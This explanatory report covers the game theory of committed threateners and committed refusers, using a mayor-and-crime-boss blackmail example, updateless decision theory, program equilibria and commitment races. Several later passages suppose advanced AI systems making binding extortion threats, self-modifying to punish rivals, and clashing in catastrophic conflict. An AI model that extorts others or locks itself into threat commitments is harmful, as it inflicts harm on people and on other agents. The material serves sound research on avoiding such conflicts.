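# Committed threateners against committed refusers: does either side have priority?

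## What are a committed threatener and a committed refuser?

In game theory and decision theory, a *committed threatener* is an agent bound to make a threat, and to carry it out if refused, whatever the other side's policy is. A *committed refuser* is an agent bound never to concede to a threat, whatever the threatener's policy is. Committing to refuse is a well-known defence against agents who threaten only when they expect to benefit, because they have no motive to threaten someone who will certainly not give in. It doesn't deter a threatener who is committed to threatening regardless. When a committed threatener meets a committed refuser, the threat is carried out and both suffer a harm that neither wanted. The dispute is over whether either commitment has *priority*, meaning that there is a reason, beyond each side's wish to win, why it should stand and the other side should adapt to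 it.

### Threats, warnings and offers

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) sorted announcements of the form "I shall do X unless you do Y" by who would suffer from X. The announcement is a warning if X would be worse for the hearer but not for the speaker, and a threat if X would be worse for both. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, because one would want to call them anyway, while telling the trespasser that one will shoot is a threat. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that an offer proposes to make the hearer better off than some baseline. The baseline here is the situation in which nobody threatens anybody.

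David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adds the condition that the target, the party who must concede or refuse, must prefer conceding to suffering the threatened harm. Otherwise the threat gives the target no reason to concede. In Gauthier's example, a lane joins two farms to the public road. The farmer at the far end decides to stop helping with the upkeep, expecting the nearer farmer, who needs the lane, to maintain it alone. The nearer farmer answers that in that case nobody will maintain it. Carrying this out would hurt both of them, and the nearer farmer would rather do all the work than lose the lane. So the nearer farmer is making a threat in the strict sense, although only to stop a free rider, and calling it a threat does not imply anything about who is in the right.

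Gauthier also distinguishes threats from assurances. A farmer who promises help in return for help expects to have to give it if the promise works, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. Execution, which means carrying out the harm after a refusal, is a sign that the threat has failed.

### The mayor and the crime boss

A crime boss knows a newly elected mayor's dark secrets. The boss can threaten to expose the mayor unless the mayor does what the boss wants. If the mayor concedes, the boss gets 20 and the mayor gets −10. If the mayor refuses and the boss carries out the threat, the boss gets −1 and the mayor gets −100. If the boss makes no threat, both get 0.

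Assume for now that the boss cannot withdraw a threat after making it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe such a threat in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer starts a computer program that will publish material damaging to both blackmailer and victim unless the victim pays within 24 hours. The blackmailer cannot stop the program once it is running, so the blackmailer's only decision is whether to start it.

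Suppose first that a mayor and a boss have made no commitments. If the boss makes the threat, the mayor concedes, because conceding yields −10 instead of −100. The boss foresees this and makes the threat, because doing so yields 20 instead of 0.

Now suppose that nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion, and that the mayor livestreams a session implanting the suggestion never to give in to blackmail. The mayor can no longer concede, so the boss would get −1 by making the threat and 0 by keeping quiet. The boss therefore keeps quiet, and the mayor loses nothing, having given up the option of conceding and losing only 10.

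The boss has to be quite sure of the refusal for this to work. If the boss thinks the mayor will concede with probability *p*, the threat is worth 20*p* − (1 − *p*), or 21*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* exceeds 1/21, a little under 5 percent. Even a mayor who is 90 percent likely to refuse is therefore worth threatening. This is why the suggestion has to be unbreakable and the mayor needs the livestream.

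The method works so well that every new mayor soon adopts it. The next candidate has plenty to hide, expects to win, and plans to see the hypnotist on the first day in office. On election night, the candidate receives a video of the boss being given an unbreakable hypnotic suggestion to blackmail the new mayor, even if the mayor has become unable to concede. The boss can no longer choose to stay silent. If the mayor goes to the hypnotist as planned, the boss gets −1 and the mayor −100. If the mayor cancels the appointment and concedes, the mayor gets −10. The earlier mayors' refusal protected them by making the threat unprofitable, but this boss will threaten whether or not it is profitable.

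### What it takes to be committed

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, define a commitment as a limitation of one's own space of actions. They consider only absolutely binding commitments, because even the possibility of a breach could destroy a commitment's credibility. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) shows how this happens with blackmail. An agent gains by adopting a policy of never paying blackmailers. But if the agent remains free to drop the policy, it is profitable to do so once the blackmail arrives, and a blackmailer who can work this out again has a reason to make the threat.

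Schelling gives several real examples of committed refusers, people who have lost the power to comply with a threat. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and the lock. Banks put time locks on their vaults. A police officer with numbered, unerasable traffic tickets can write down the licence number before speaking to the driver, after which no threat from the driver can get the ticket withdrawn. His examples of committed threateners include a motorist who speeds up until stopping is impossible. He also cites a passage from an old history of India about the Bhats and Charans, revered bards who carried bullion through country where a strong escort would not have been enough. If a robber approached, the bard announced that he would wound himself, and if the robber persisted, he would stab himself through the heart. Few robbers wanted to be responsible for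 shedding sacred blood. The bards kept their word because the standing of their caste depended on it.

Every threat depends on the target's act, since it is carried out only if the target doesn't concede. A committed threatener's threat does not also depend on the target's policy. This requires more than reliably carrying out threats. Parfit describes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats but makes only those that look worth making, and who would therefore leave a known "threat-ignorer" alone. Gauthier comes closer with an agent whose policy covers making threats as well as enforcing them, but who still makes only threats with a good expected return. A committed threatener does not have this restriction. Parfit saw that a threatener could go further than his threat-fulfiller. In his story of one islander enslaving another by threats, he remarks that the master had "foolishly"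 not threatened to ignore a change in the slave's dispositions.

A commitment can influence the other side only if they know about it, and most of the arguments assume *transparency*, meaning that each side can see the other's policy or disposition. Parfit's transparent people cannot lie convincingly, perhaps because somebody has invented a cheap and accurate lie detector. Accurate prediction has the same effect. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an agent that faces an accurate predictor can regard its own way of deciding as no less visible than a public commitment, and so can get the benefits of commitment without a hypnotist or a time lock.

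Without transparency, two committed agents meet by accident. Harrenstein and colleagues describe a small game in which one player would ordinarily get 1 and the other 3. The first player can raise their payoff to 2 by convincingly committing to an otherwise inferior move, and the second can secure the 3 by convincingly making their own commitment. If both commit and neither convinces the other, both get 0. Better communication would have prevented this, but it wouldn't help the mayor and the boss once both have been to the hypnotist. The mayor has seen the video and the boss has watched the livestream, but each is still bound to go ahead.

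### The four pairings

An agent is *responsive* if it takes the other side's policy as given and chooses the best response to it. Each side may be committed or responsive, so there are four pairings.

| | Responsive mayor | Committed refuser as mayor |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsive boss** | Undetermined | No threat: boss 0, mayor 0 |
| **Committed threatener as boss** | Concession: boss 20, mayor −10 | Clash: boss −1, mayor −100 |

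A committed agent that meets a responsive one gets its best available outcome. Two committed agents produce a *clash*, the worst outcome in the table for both. Whether to commit is therefore itself a strategic decision, which each side makes first in the *commitment game*.

The top left cell stays open because two combinations of policies are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. In one, the boss threatens and the mayor concedes. In the other, the mayor's policy is to refuse and the boss stays silent. The rule "do what is best against the other" is consistent with both.

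Further detail about the situation can determine which side prevails. If the mayor decides only after the threat has arrived, the boss threatens and the mayor concedes under subgame perfection, the condition game theorists usually impose that each step of a plan be the best one from that point on. If instead the boss predicts the mayor's policy before doing anything, and the mayor chooses a policy with this in mind, the mayor refuses and the boss makes no threat. If the boss can call the threat off, the threat is empty, because executing it after a refusal lowers the boss's payoff by 1 and brings in nothing. A boss who looks only forward will not execute it, and the mayor knows this. If the boss and mayor are computer programs, and each begins by running the other to find out what it will do, neither program ever finishes, so there is no answer.

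### Causal and updateless decision theory

Much of the disagreement about that open cell comes from two accounts of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares its possible acts while holding fixed everything they do not cause. In Mechanical Blackmail, the victim would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. The program is already running and the victim's choice cannot change that, so a causal agent pays. The blackmailer, who can predict the victim perfectly, started the program because the victim would pay.

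Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first proposed, evaluates policies instead of single acts. In LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent asks which mapping from observations to actions looks best by the beliefs it held before observing anything, and then follows that mapping. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) puts this more simply, saying that the agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to do. An updateless agent refuses Mechanical Blackmail because, from that earlier standpoint, refusing means that the letter never comes.

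An updateless agent is not necessarily a committed refuser. What it does depends on which situations it thought likely beforehand, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee all of them. A mayor who settled on a policy before anyone had imagined a hypnotised boss may have chosen the wrong one. The theory can also support threateners. In LessWrong's example, Alice benefits from being the sort of person who would hunt down a thief even at a loss to herself, provided that thieves then mostly leave her alone.

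### Priority, and who will in fact win

Suppose the mayor and the boss can both commit themselves, and each can see what the other has done. The boss adapts by making no threat to a committed refuser, and the mayor adapts by conceding to a committed threatener. One side has priority if there is a reason, other than wanting that side to win, why the other should adapt to its commitment.

The payoffs alone don't give either side priority. The mayor saves 90 by giving way to a committed boss, and the boss saves 1 by giving way to a committed mayor. Each therefore has a motive to give way if the other won't, and to hold firm if the other will give way.

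Who will win is a different question, and often an easier one. Schelling answers it by looking at who can commit and, if both can, who does so first. Other factors also matter, such as whose messages get through and who has more to lose. The boss might well be the likelier winner, since the boss risks 1 for the chance of 20, while the mayor risks an extra 90 to save 10. That may be an excellent reason for the mayor to pay on election night, but it does not explain why the mayor, rather than the boss, should have been the one to face an opponent who was already committed.

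The refuser might also have priority and still suffer the clash, because the boss in the video no longer responds to reasons. A reason for priority can influence the agents only earlier, while they are still deciding what to commit to.

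## Why would a reason to refuse also be a reason to threaten?

The mayor's case for committing to refuse depends on the boss adapting to that commitment. The boss can reason in the same way. A mayor who always makes the best reply will pay a boss who is committed to carrying out his threat, so a boss who expects to face such a mayor benefits from making that commitment.

Set out step by step, the *symmetry argument* runs as follows:

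1. A responsive threatener makes no threat to a committed refuser. A target who expects the threatener to be responsive therefore gains by committing to refuse.
2. A responsive target concedes to a committed threatener. A threatener who expects the target to be responsive therefore gains by committing to threaten.
3. Both commitments pay for the same reason, which is that the other side adapts to a policy it cannot change.
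4. Anyone who accepts this as a reason for the target to commit must therefore accept it as a reason for the threatener to commit.
5. If both sides act on it, neither adapts, and the result is a clash.

The reasoning "commit, and the other side will adapt" supports threateners and refusers equally well, so it can't be what gives refusers priority. This argument doesn't defend threats, but anyone who accepts the reasoning for the mayor and rejects it for the boss has to point to a relevant difference between the two roles.

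Sympathy for the mayor can lead us to assume too quickly that committed refusers have priority. Suppose Ben is about to eat Ann's chocolate, and Ann announces that she will tweak his nose if he does, although retaliating would leave her worse off too. Strictly speaking, Ann is making a threat and Ben is its target. Ben can commit himself to eating the chocolate whatever Ann has committed herself to. If committed refusers had priority simply because they are refusers, Ann ought to back down and Ben would get the chocolate. Anyone who wants both Ann and the mayor to come out ahead needs another principle, perhaps one about who is entitled to what.

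### Two statements of the argument

James Faville, a researcher who has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, states the argument most directly. Faville questioned whether updateless agents that followed a bargaining rule of Yudkowsky's would be safe from threats, because target and threatener face a "prima facie symmetric decision problem". Each can use a strategy that depends on the other's strategy or one that does not. Both have an incentive to choose an independent strategy, targets because it induces threateners not to threaten, and threateners because it induces targets to give in.

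Independent strategies can be subtle. Faville's examples include refusing all threats, but also refusing them only to the extent that Yudkowsky's rule prescribes, as long as the target does so regardless of why the threatener made the threat. A dependent target might refuse more often when the threatener had accurately predicted its response before deciding whether to threaten, and less often when the threatener had not. But this gives threateners a reason not to make the prediction. Faville claims the symmetry only "prima facie", and allows that further differences between the roles might break it in either direction.

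Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, finds the same difficulty in bargaining between advanced AI systems. Under a common proposal, an agent commits to asking for a fair share and is more likely to reject a counterpart's demand the more unfair it is. This can work if the counterpart takes the policy as given and makes its best reply, but DiGiovanni asks why anyone should be confident that it will. The fair bargainer deliberately doesn't base its policy on the counterpart's, so as to avoid being exploited, and the counterpart may reason similarly. It may expect many agents to comply with an unconditional demand, and so demand more.

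A commenter suggested that agents could avoid clashes by inspecting each other, since an agent that sees its counterpart will refuse a high demand can make a lower one. DiGiovanni replied that this reasoning "can just be turned on its head", because an agent that sees its counterpart has committed to a high demand can equally well accept it. Inspection lets the side that can still adjust avoid a clash, but it does not determine which side that should be.

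An agent that ordinarily maximises its expected payoff might do better by adopting a nearly absolute rule against letting others exploit it, but a threatener can adopt a nearly absolute rule against settling for a fair outcome. If exploitation means that the exploiter benefits, nobody can exploit the first agent, since a boss who threatens a committed refuser never gets the 20. But the commitment to refuse doesn't limit the mayor's losses, and the mayor can still end up with −100. The boss's commitment likewise ensures that the mayor gets −10 at best, without guaranteeing the boss anything better than −1.

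### The commitment game in numbers

The strength of each side's reason to commit can be calculated from the running payoffs. This report's own calculation assumes that when two responsive agents meet, a coin flip decides between "threat and concession", worth 20 to the boss and −10 to the mayor, and "no threat", worth 0 to both. On average the boss then gets 10 and the mayor −5.

| | Responsive mayor | Committed refuser as mayor |
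|---|---|---|
| **Responsive boss** | boss 10, mayor −5 | boss 0, mayor 0 |
| **Committed threatener as boss** | boss 20, mayor −10 | boss −1, mayor −100 |

Suppose the mayor and the boss choose at the same time whether to bind themselves. If the mayor stays responsive, the boss prefers to bind, which gives the boss 20 instead of 10. If the mayor binds, the boss prefers to stay responsive, which gives 0 instead of −1. Likewise, the mayor prefers to bind if the boss stays responsive, which gives the mayor 0 instead of −5, and to stay responsive if the boss binds, which gives −10 instead of −100.

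There are therefore two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the boss binds and the mayor adapts, and in the other the roles are reversed. They are not in equilibrium if both adapt, because each would gain by binding, or if both bind, because each would gain by giving way.

In a third, mixed equilibrium, each side binds with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between binding and staying responsive. Let *q* be the probability that the mayor binds. A boss who binds expects 20(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 20 − 21*q*, while a boss who stays responsive expects 10(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 10/11. Let *p* be the probability that the boss binds. A mayor who binds expects −100*p*, while a mayor who stays responsive expects −10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or −5 − 5*p*. These are equal when *p* is 1/19.

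In this mixed equilibrium, the two sides clash with probability 1/19 × 10/11 = 10/209, or about 4.8 percent. The mayor pays without a clash equally often, and there is no threat in the remaining 90.4 percent of cases. The average payoffs are about 0.9 for the boss and −5.3 for the mayor. Both would do better, getting 10 and −5, if they could agree to stay responsive.

The same two fractions are the probabilities at which committing stops making sense for each side. The boss gains by committing unless the mayor is at least 10/11, or about 91 percent, likely to have committed. The mayor gains by committing only if the boss is less than 1/19, or about 5 percent, likely to have committed. Both have the same kind of reason to commit, but the mayor's disappears at a much lower probability because a clash leaves the mayor 90 worse off than conceding would.

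The two sides may also estimate these probabilities differently. If a boss thinks that half of all mayors bind themselves, binding is worth 9.5 to the boss and staying responsive is worth 5. If a mayor thinks that only one boss in a hundred binds, binding is worth −1 to the mayor and staying responsive is worth −5.05. Both calculate correctly from their own estimates, so both bind and are certain to clash.

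Updateless decision theory does not remove this danger. DiGiovanni grants that it may prevent one kind of foolish commitment, which an agent makes only because it has not yet thought of some impartial solution. But two updateless agents that both avoid taking account of each other's demands are still playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. Each agent has a reason to drive on to the extent that it expected the other to swerve before learning anything about it. Nothing guarantees that the two started from the same expectations.

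DiGiovanni regards aggressive demands as generally riskier than fair ones, and still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. The objection is to being confident of that merely because refusing looks like a good policy. Which of the three equilibria agents would reach is a separate problem of equilibrium selection.

### Why a conditional commitment does not settle it

So far a commitment has meant ignoring the other side's policy, but a commitment can also depend on that policy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) suggests that AI systems might make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Such a system could promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if its counterpart is committed to the same strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting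 whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both systems make the conditional commitment, the temptation to defect is gone and they both cooperate.

The boss and the mayor could make a similar pact to stay responsive. Each would promise not to make a binding commitment if the other promised the same, and they would get 10 and −5 instead of risking a clash. But the mayor would rather have a pact under which the boss makes no threats, and the boss would rather have one under which the mayor pays. Either could refuse to sign anything else, so they would then be disputing whose pact to sign instead of whose commitment should stand.

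DiGiovanni describes this as the difference between a collective action problem and a bargaining problem. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on which outcome they want and need a way to reach it, whereas in a bargaining problem they disagree about which outcome to aim for, even though each candidate would be better for everyone than conflict. Better ways of making commitments solve the first problem, but they may leave the second unsolved or give each side a more effective way to insist on the outcome it prefers.

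### What if one side already gets its way?

The two sides may be less symmetric in practice than the coin flip makes them look. If the mayor decides only after a threat has arrived, the boss gets 20 from a responsive mayor with or without a commitment, and so gains nothing by committing. But the mayor gains 10 by committing against a responsive boss, so only the refuser has an immediate reason to commit.

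The position is reversed if the mayor chooses a policy knowing that the boss will predict it. If both are responsive, the mayor then already gets 0, the best available payoff, and so gains nothing by binding. The boss, however, can raise a payoff of 0 to 20 by binding. So the first two steps of the symmetry argument both hold in full only if neither side can count on getting its way when both are responsive.

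This limits the argument without refuting it. A side that already gets its way may still want to commit before its opponent can take that advantage away. The boss was in this position before mayors started going to the hypnotist. The boss made the video to protect an existing advantage, and that reason held only if the boss acted before the new mayor's appointment.

### The boss and the mayor as programs

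A bolder version of the argument leaves out hypnosis and blackmail and treats both sides as computer programs. Program C, the crime boss, outputs 1 to threaten and 0 to stay silent. Program M, the mayor, outputs 1 to concede and 0 to refuse. Each program can inspect the other's code. A committed agent is a program whose output does not depend on the other program, so there is no separate act of committing.

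Five pairs of programs cover the main possibilities:

| Boss's program C | Mayor's program M | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten if M would concede, otherwise stay silent | Refuse if C is this conditional program | No threat |
| Always threaten | Not specified | Undetermined |
| Always threaten | Refuse if C is the conditional program, otherwise concede | Threat and concession |
| Always threaten | Always refuse | Clash |
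| Run M, and threaten if M would concede | Run C, and refuse if C would then stay silent, otherwise concede | Neither program ever finishes |

The first pair corresponds to the well-known defence against blackmail. C threatens only if a threat would work, and M recognises this and refuses, so C outputs 0. The second pair represents the boss in the video, and it has no definite result because knowing that the boss will threaten doesn't determine what the mayor will do. The next two pairs specify the mayor's response. A mayor who adapts to the unconditional boss pays, while one who refuses unconditionally suffers the harm.

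The mayor's program in the third pair adapts to the kind of boss it faces, which gives a boss who knows about it a reason to become a committed threatener. The program refuses bosses who calculate and concedes to bosses who don't, so the mayor gets 0 against the first kind and avoids the −100 against the second. A boss choosing what to run against it would therefore get 0 with the conditional program and 20 with the unconditional one.

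The boss can also write the mirror image of this program, which threatens mayors who calculate and leaves unconditional refusers alone. A mayor facing it would get −10 by calculating and 0 by refusing unconditionally. Either side can therefore benefit from being the more sophisticated calculator, since a sophisticated boss can exploit a simple responsive mayor and a sophisticated mayor can deter a simple responsive boss.

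In the last pair, each program waits for the other's answer. Real agents would presumably stop simulating each other at some point, and some programs do too. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proves that programs in one such family always halt against each other. At every level of simulation, each program has a small probability of acting without running the other, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

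However, halting does not determine whether the boss or the mayor should give way. In this game, each side adapts to the other by copying its output, since the boss threatens if the mayor would concede and the mayor concedes if the boss would threaten. The outcome so depends on what each program does when it skips the simulation. The boss makes no threat if both programs output 0 at that point, and the mayor pays if both output 1.

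Suppose that the boss's default is to threaten, the mayor's is to refuse, and they randomise independently. If the probability of skipping is small, each program ends up with its own default about half the time and the other's default the rest of the time, so the boss threatens and the mayor refuses in about a quarter of cases. Choosing a default is much the same decision as choosing whether to commit.

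### How much the relabelling proves

According to the bolder argument, a commitment to refuse and a commitment to threaten are logically symmetric because what the 0s and 1s in these programs stand for is arbitrary. Any abstract solution would then have to be symmetric too. Changing what the numbers represent could turn a proof that targets can always protect themselves into a proof that they never can.

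But in game theory, a symmetry must preserve the payoffs as well as rename the moves. According to *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019), John Nash's general definition counts a game as symmetric if, for any two players, some automorphism (a relabelling of players and moves that preserves the payoffs) maps one to the other. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) likewise requires each player's payoff to match that of the player who takes their place in the relabelled outcome.

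The original blackmail game fails this test. The boss has one best outcome, in which the mayor pays. The mayor has two outcomes tied for best, because without a threat it doesn't matter whether the mayor would have conceded. So no relabelling can turn one set of preferences into the other, even if the payoffs are rescaled.

The commitment game comes much closer. Doubling the mayor's payoffs and then adding 20 to each changes the scale on which they are expressed without affecting any of the mayor's choices. With the coin flip, the two sides then compare as follows:

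| Outcome for the player concerned | Boss | Mayor, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Committed, against a responsive opponent | 20 | 20 |
| Both responsive | 10 | 10 |
| Responsive, against a committed opponent | 0 | 0 |
| Both committed | −1 | −180 |

The two players rank the four outcomes in the same order, which is enough for the symmetry argument to give both a reason to commit. Their payoffs are also the same in every outcome except the clash. But the clash is what makes committing dangerous, and their payoffs from it differ enormously.

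*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* defines a solution that respects an exact symmetry as one in which players in matching positions make matching choices with the same probability. This excludes both equilibria in which one side binds and the other adapts, leaving only the mixed one. If a clash were worth −1 to both sides on the common scale, each would bind with probability 10/11, and they would clash about 83 percent of the time. If it were worth −180 to both, each would bind with probability 1/19, and they would clash about 0.3 percent of the time. The labels 0 and 1 are the same in both cases, so one cannot tell from them whether a symmetric solution is fairly safe or disastrous.

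The relabelling therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. It shows that any argument for refusing that relies only on the benefits of ignoring the other program must also work for threatening. It does not show that every solution to an actual threat must treat both sides alike. A solution could use differences in payoffs, in how easily each side can discover the other's policy, or in numbers, since one boss may face many mayors who can cooperate. The symmetry argument does not show that the sides are equal in any of these respects, or that a difference would give either side priority.

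### Could the two sides notice that they reason alike?

If the boss and the mayor really are following the same reasoning, perhaps they can take that into account. Suppose both know that they use the same decision procedure. Each can then infer that if the procedure recommends committing, both will commit and get −1 and −100. If it recommends staying responsive, they will get 10 and −5. Both would prefer the procedure to recommend staying responsive.

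DiGiovanni doubts that agents can usually rely on such a close connection. They may have to make important bargaining decisions before they are capable enough to find the best way of reasoning, if there is one. Two agents that accept the same decision theory may still model the situation differently or attend to different evidence. The best bargaining method also depends on the opponent, so agents that have learned from different opponents may have learned different methods.

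Even a perfectly shared procedure can recommend different actions for different roles. It might recommend that targets refuse and threateners stay silent, or that threateners threaten and targets pay. Both recommendations avoid a clash. With the payoffs in the running example, an agent equally likely to be the boss or the mayor would average 0 under the first and 5 under the second, so the second is better. If paying lowered the mayor's payoff by 30 instead of 10, the second would average −5 and the first would be better. To favour refusers, a shared procedure must therefore draw on something about the two roles besides the fact that either side can commit.

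## Does the side that commits first win?

On election night the mayor faces a boss who has already committed, so paying seems sensible. Earlier bosses faced mayors who had already been to the hypnotist, and those bosses sensibly kept quiet. Perhaps priority goes to whoever commits first, whether threatener or refuser, and whoever comes second has to adapt.

### The baron and the countess

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) describes a threatener with this kind of advantage, in a model based on a presentation by Yudkowsky at a decision theory workshop. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. Revealing it would be equally bad for both of them.

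| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals** | baron −90, countess −110 | baron −100, countess −100 |
| **Baron stays silent** | baron 10, countess −10 | baron 0, countess 0 |

Without commitments, the countess would not pay and the baron would not reveal anything. The baron is 100 better off staying silent whatever the countess does, and she is 10 better off keeping her money whatever he does. He can therefore extract money from her only if he can commit himself.

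The baron chooses a tactic, which specifies what he will do if the countess pays and what he will do if she doesn't. The countess only chooses whether to pay. To choose well, each has to predict the other, which could lead to an endless regress. Armstrong avoids this by having the baron consider each tactic in turn, assume the countess already knows he has adopted it, and work out her best reply.

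| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | 10 | −10 |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |

The baron picks blackmail and the countess pays. He never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. He could also threaten to burn down his palace, provided he can still bind himself to do it.

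This works only if he is nearly certain that she will pay. If she pays with probability *p*, blackmail is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 100, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 10/11, about 91 percent. The crime boss needed a probability of only about 5 percent, because the boss loses 1 instead of 100 when a threat fails.

In the model, the baron gets his certainty by reading the countess's source code. His program first checks whether she would accept his behaviour as a fixed fact. If so, it tries the four tactics and keeps the best. If the countess doesn't yet know his tactic, her program runs his until the tactic appears. It then takes the tactic as fixed and compares paying with not paying. The two programs predict each other correctly, but Armstrong warns that they may do badly or never finish against other opponents.

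Yudkowsky called the baron's position a *superior epistemic vantage*. The baron chooses his tactic according to how the countess would respond to it, while she takes it as given. His advantage is that he commits first, even though he acts last. He decides whether to reveal the affair after seeing whether she has paid, but he settled his tactic long before then. Omega, the predictor in the thought experiment called Newcomb's problem, has the same vantage. It puts a million pounds in a box only if it predicts that the player will take that box alone, and this rule is already in place when the player chooses.

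### Can both have the advantage?

The baron has the advantage over the countess only if he is right that she treats his tactic as settled, and the same condition applies to her in reverse. They can't both be right, because he can't treat her tactic as settled while choosing his own by how she would respond.

Harrenstein and colleagues describe a similar conflict between two conditional commitments. One player commits to playing top if the other plays left, and bottom otherwise. The other commits to playing right if the first plays top, and left otherwise. No pair of moves satisfies both commitments, so at least one player must break theirs.

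The baron and the countess can still both *believe* that they have the vantage. He commits to blackmail, expecting her to treat this as fixed, and she commits to never paying, expecting the same of him. They then both get −100. The argument shows that they can't both win, but it doesn't rule out this outcome.

Nothing in the model guarantees the baron the vantage, either. In the comments on *The Blackmail Equation*, Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that the countess must be at the baron's mercy. The baron wins if he has the vantage, but this shows only that he can blackmail a countess built in a particular way. She could instead decide not to pay, whatever he does. Blackmailing that countess gets the baron −100 and keeping quiet gets him 0, so if he compares the same four tactics, he will leave her alone.

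Armstrong agreed that his list gave the conditions under which a countess is vulnerable to blackmail. But he argued that a countess already in the inferior position can't leave it, because if she could stop treating the baron's tactic as fixed, she was never really treating it as fixed. This is true by definition, but it gives her no reason to treat the tactic as fixed in the first place.

Another commenter doubted that the baron's advantage came from what he knew. The commenter argued that since the two can read each other's source code, the advantage lies in how they use their knowledge, and a countess who lets the baron exploit her knowledge must have a defective decision procedure. Armstrong replied that nobody yet had a procedure that reliably accepted offers and rejected threats, so "defective" covered every procedure that anyone could then design.

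The countess's side can gain the same advantage. Her brother, the Archduke of Respectability, might announce that he will shoot the baron if the baron blackmails her or reveals the affair. If the baron has to take this as fixed, he stays silent. The archduke wins the way the baron would have, because his opponent treats his conditional policy as settled.

### Is there a "first"?

One reader of *The Blackmail Equation* concluded that "who precommits first wins." Once the baron has committed himself, the countess gains nothing by doing the same, because he will carry out the threat anyway. Her commitment helps only if he knows about it before he makes the threat. The reader added that if commitments are public and the baron does threaten her, she can't have been committed to refusing. That follows only if the baron, unlike the boss in the video, would leave a committed refuser alone.

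Another commenter replied that neither side commits first, because an agent's source code already determines what the agent will do in every situation. Making a commitment is just discovering, or revealing, what was already true. If the countess is the kind of agent who refuses, she was that kind of agent before the baron spoke, so he can't have committed before her.

A third participant tried to translate between the two views. In this participant's account, an agent has committed first if it acts now as though it had always been committed, and too late if it acts that way only from the next occasion onwards. The date of the commitment doesn't matter in itself. But an agent who learns of the other side's commitment while still undecided will be tempted to make an exception in this one case, and in this sense the first to commit can win.

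An agent can also change its own code, much as the boss did by visiting the hypnotist. On the timeless view this makes no difference, because the original code determined whether the agent would rewrite itself. If the baron expects the countess not to pay barons who have rewritten themselves, he has no reason to rewrite himself. Yudkowsky starts from a similar idea when he argues that committing earlier should make no difference.

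The timeless view is right that two fixed programs have fixed outputs, but order can still matter because neither agent knows the outputs in advance. Martín Soto (2024) makes this point in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. While two agents are still working out what to do, each is uncertain about both decisions and may believe that its own choice will influence the other's. One agent can then go first in *logical time*, the order in which decisions depend on one another, but it will have thought less about its strategy.

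Logical order may be the reverse of clock order. Suppose a student with political ambitions works out that any future boss will make a video, and so decides to become the sort of politician who pays. The boss won't commit for thirty years, but the student's decision depends on the boss's, so the boss is first in logical time.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what happens when both sides try to be first in this sense and choose entirely by expected consequences, without caring how their present options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and not retaliate, but give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is at stake. They bully opponents who can still adapt and yield to those who can't, so when two of them play Chicken, the first to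 throw out the steering wheel wins.

If the boss would behave the same way whether or not the mayor looked first, looking before committing would always be at least as good for the mayor. A mayor who looks can pay a committed boss and refuse any other, getting −10 or 0. A mayor who commits to refusing without looking gets −100 if the boss is committed and 0 otherwise.

But whether the boss commits to a threat may depend on whether the mayor checks for one before deciding. A boss who predicts that the mayor will check and then adapt has a reason to commit. If the mayor is going to commit to refusing without checking, a boss who is still free to respond will not make the threat. The mayor therefore has an incentive to commit without waiting to see what the other side does, and so does the boss.

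Ignorance can therefore be an advantage. An agent that knows almost nothing about its opponent may settle on an aggressive demand, and a better informed opponent that foresees this may accept it. Thinking longer gives an agent more chances to discover an opponent's commitment that it then feels obliged to accommodate.

Both sides can reason in this way. If each commits before learning about the other, neither is first in logical time, and they clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and punish bullies. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. These standard formulas for dividing gains can give different results. Years later the systems meet and end up locked in a war. Both had meant only to defend themselves, and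 each would see itself as the refuser and its opponent as the threatener.

One objection is that a capable agent would foresee this and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit applies before the agent is capable enough to do so. All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each does better by committing a little sooner than the rest.

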